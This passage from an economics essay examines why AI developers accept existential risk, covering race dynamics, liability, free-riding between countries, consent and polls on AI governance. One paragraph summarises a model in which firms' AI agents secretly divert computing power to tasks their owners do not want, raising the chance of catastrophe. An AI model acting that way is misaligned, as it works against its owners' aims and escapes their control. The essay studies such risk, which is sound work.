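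This cannot explain the behaviour of someone who believes the higher figures. Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent while raising billions of dollars for xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). However, a developer may believe the danger from AI is high in general but much lower if the right people build it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

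This is a fair criticism of a model that treats the risk as given, but someone still has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough, and "very small" might mean 1 percent to one person and 0.01 percent to another. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

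### "Whatever happens is going to happen"

The fourth explanation is that somebody else will build AI anyway. Amodei wrote that careful developers who stayed out might leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Jones described the same reasoning to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. He said each AI lab thinks, "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen". A lab may also think it is safer than its rivals, which gives it another reason to take part.

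Suppose the rivals' AI carries a 10 percent risk of killing the founder whether or not the founder joins them. Then even the tiny benefit of extra wealth is reason enough to join. But if joining raised the risk by more than about 0.012 percentage points, a founder with γ = 2 should stay out. If joining lowered the risk from 10 to 9 percent, the extra safety would be worth more than 80 times as much to the founder as becoming ten times richer.

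A rich person can have a good selfish reason to build AI they consider dangerous, provided they are right that their involvement makes it safer. But every company can believe this about itself. Amodei acknowledges that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has tried to balance this against its influence on other companies' safety practices. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the net effect is good, because nobody can observe what the field would look like without Anthropic.

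*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) turns this reasoning into a formal model of two players racing to deploy AI. If one waits, the other goes first, and a catastrophe would ruin both of them whoever caused it. Because a player's loss from a catastrophe is the same whether they go first or second, only the prize affects their choice. A bigger catastrophe therefore does not make either player more careful, but it makes the race worse for society and so widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy AI although the expected result is negative.

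The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. Tan discusses a different model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected damage from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. The size of the danger can deter players from starting a race, but in Tan's model it no longer deters them once each expects the other to deploy.

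One of Tan's two proposed remedies is to make whoever deploys a dangerous AI liable for the damage to everybody, which in the model is twice the loss that one player suffers. Tan recognises that no court could collect damages after an extinction, but argues that developers cannot know in advance whether a failure would cause a lesser disaster or end humanity, so the threat of having to pay for a lesser disaster also discourages them from risking extinction. This works only if a survivable disaster is reasonably likely and the company could pay for it.

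The other remedy is to have the winning developer share its gains, for example through a windfall clause. Developers then have less reason to take risks in order to be first, even though the public has more reason to accept those risks.

Investors can add to the problem even when they are not racing competitors. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to tasks the owners do not want. As the total diverted rises, so does the probability of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. Each owner allows for this possible loss but treats its probability as fixed, because one firm can hardly change it. In the simplest version of the model, owners invest too much, and a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off.

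But Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, also found that expanding AI can reduce total diversion. In an economy with two sectors, expanding AI in one can raise prices in the other enough to draw that sector's AI agents back to useful work. An externality is therefore a reason to expect the wrong amount of investment, but it doesn't prove that every kind of AI investment is too high.

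### The most willing person decides

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few people, such as political leaders or the heads of leading AI companies, will probably decide whether to deploy the most powerful AI. They call this a "dictatorial" way of combining preferences. They write that the public appearances and careers of such leaders suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". If so, humanity would behave as if it were much less cautious than its average member, or even as if it enjoyed risk.

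Their evidence about the personalities of these leaders is thin, and they add that competition or geopolitics might force cautious people to gamble too. But the conclusion does not depend on personality, because people who find the risk unacceptable are less likely to start an AI company, and those who change their minds can leave. When several groups could each build a dangerous AI, whether anyone does depends on the group willing to accept the most risk, not on the average group. Suppose there are twenty such groups, and each has a one-in-ten chance of judging the risk acceptable. If they decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

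In the risk models, a typical person's curvature may therefore describe how much risk society should accept but not how much it will. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a curvature of 1 or less, which gives a far higher cutoff in their model, partly represents a world where unusually bold people decide for everyone.

### Countries that leave safety to others

Governments could correct the externality within their own borders, but each mostly considers the interests of its own citizens. Chevalier noted in her comment on Jones that he does not say who would do the spending he recommends. His comparison with Covid-19 may also be too favourable. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own population first. But a country that paid to prevent human extinction would also protect people in countries that paid nothing.

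Asteroid defence has the same problem. Chevalier put US spending on it at a generous $3 billion and guessed that this had halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country, saving about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years, which gives her implied value of $0.75 million per life. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

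Her estimate is rough, and the value would be higher if the first mission had been luckier than planners could expect. It still fits what we would expect if countries free-ride. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, which would save 80,000 lives worldwide on average. About 3,400 of those lives would be American, worth $34 billion at $10 million each, so the United States should pay for the programme even if nobody else helps. A country of six million people that values lives equally highly would save 60 of its own, worth $600 million, and should wait for someone else to pay.

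Chevalier was more worried about one country restraining AI development instead of paying for research, because countries that value immediate economic gains more could keep developing it and cancel out the restraint. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to someone on a fifth of average US consumption as to someone on the average, so the poorer person would accept much more risk for the same percentage gain. The difference is small under logarithmic utility, which fits the international evidence on the value of life better.

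Few poor countries could build the most advanced AI, though, so the more immediate rivalry is between the United States and China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls very substantial in such a close race. A country less than a year ahead cannot safely delay for several years, even if its citizens would gladly do so.

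Countries can cooperate to reduce shared risks. Europe sent a spacecraft to study the results of the first American attempt to deflect an asteroid, and Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But an agreement on AI would have to overcome a temptation that doesn't exist in asteroid defence, because a country can profit from AI while making the danger worse.

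### Consent, votes and compensation

A decision-maker can use a cutoff to judge how much risk is worth taking, but the cutoff doesn't establish a right to take it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. If the same rule applied to AI, developers would need the agreement of everyone they might kill, and one refusal would be enough to stop them.

A strict requirement of consent would also forbid driving, because drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. Driving is usually defended on the grounds that nearly everyone benefits from roads, and that people who accept small risks from others impose similar ones themselves. The nine people in the example receive nothing and put nobody else in danger, so the case for asking their permission is much stronger.

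One can also defend the planner's 1.6 percent by appeal to a kind of consent, since it is the risk people would accept if, as Harsanyi imagined, they did not know which of the ten they would be. But the real nine know roughly which of the ten they are, and it is unclear why an agreement they never made should bind them.

A vote is a more practical test, since no single person can block the result. Häggström, for example, demands a solid majority of the world's population. Who votes matters a great deal. Americans are only about 4 percent of the people at risk, so in a US vote, a bare majority of them could approve the gamble for the other 96 percent. Children and future generations would have no say in any election.

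A third view is that imposing a risk is acceptable if the people exposed to it receive fair compensation, such as the tax in the table. The payment has to be large enough that they would have agreed. If someone else decides what is fair, compensation can become a way to avoid asking them whether they accept the risk.

The main objection to giving people a veto is that they may use it against those who need AI most. Suppose three people in ten consume 0.2 and would become ten times richer, while the other seven consume 1 and would gain nothing. With γ = 2, the seven would refuse any risk and win the vote. The planner would accept a risk of 22 percent, or 18 percent if every present life counts equally. People who fear becoming poorer, like the households in Chen's example, may also vote against AI that would help others.

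Compensation would solve this problem, but uncomfortably. Each of the seven would need about 46 percent more consumption to accept a 5 percent risk. If the three who gain paid for this, they would give up 60 percent of their gains to people who were already five times as rich as them. It would be fairer to ask the seven to accept some risk for the sake of the three, but that would mean dropping the requirement that the seven consent.

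The objection is weaker if the people who gain are mostly rich. In the one-in-ten example, nobody who is badly off loses anything when the nine refuse, and a modest tax would persuade the nine to accept the risk. The objection also assumes that the poor would vote for the risk themselves. A developer who cites the needs of the poor without asking them, or without planning to share the gains with them, has not answered the question of consent.

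### Who the public thinks will benefit, and who should decide

Americans mostly expect the gains from AI to be unequal. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 51 percent of workers thought that AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6 percent thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Groundwork Collaborative is an advocacy group focused on economic inequality, but an independent poll had similar results. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was unlikely to bring economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8 percent thought it very likely, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

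The risk model predicts that people who expect to gain nothing from AI would want to stop it completely. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found that Americans generally want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances. Expecting even a modest benefit is enough to explain why they don't want to stop AI, since with γ = 2 a permanent 5 percent rise in consumption would justify a risk of 0.8 percent for someone on the US average. Some respondents may also doubt that AI could kill everyone, or think that stopping it is impossible.

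People agree much less on who should be in charge of AI. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that voters in both US parties thought the public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. That choice of answers favours the public, and the poll was for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. An earlier Fox News poll asked who should oversee AI, and 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

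People want the government to act on AI but have little faith in it. In March 2026, 74 percent of Americans thought it was doing too little to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Labow reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

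More people favor sharing the gains from AI than favor any of the possible overseers. In a survey by JUST Capital, a non-profit that studies public attitudes to business, 65 percent said that everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. None of these polls included a question about how much danger people would accept in return for the money, or whether they would want a vote on it first.
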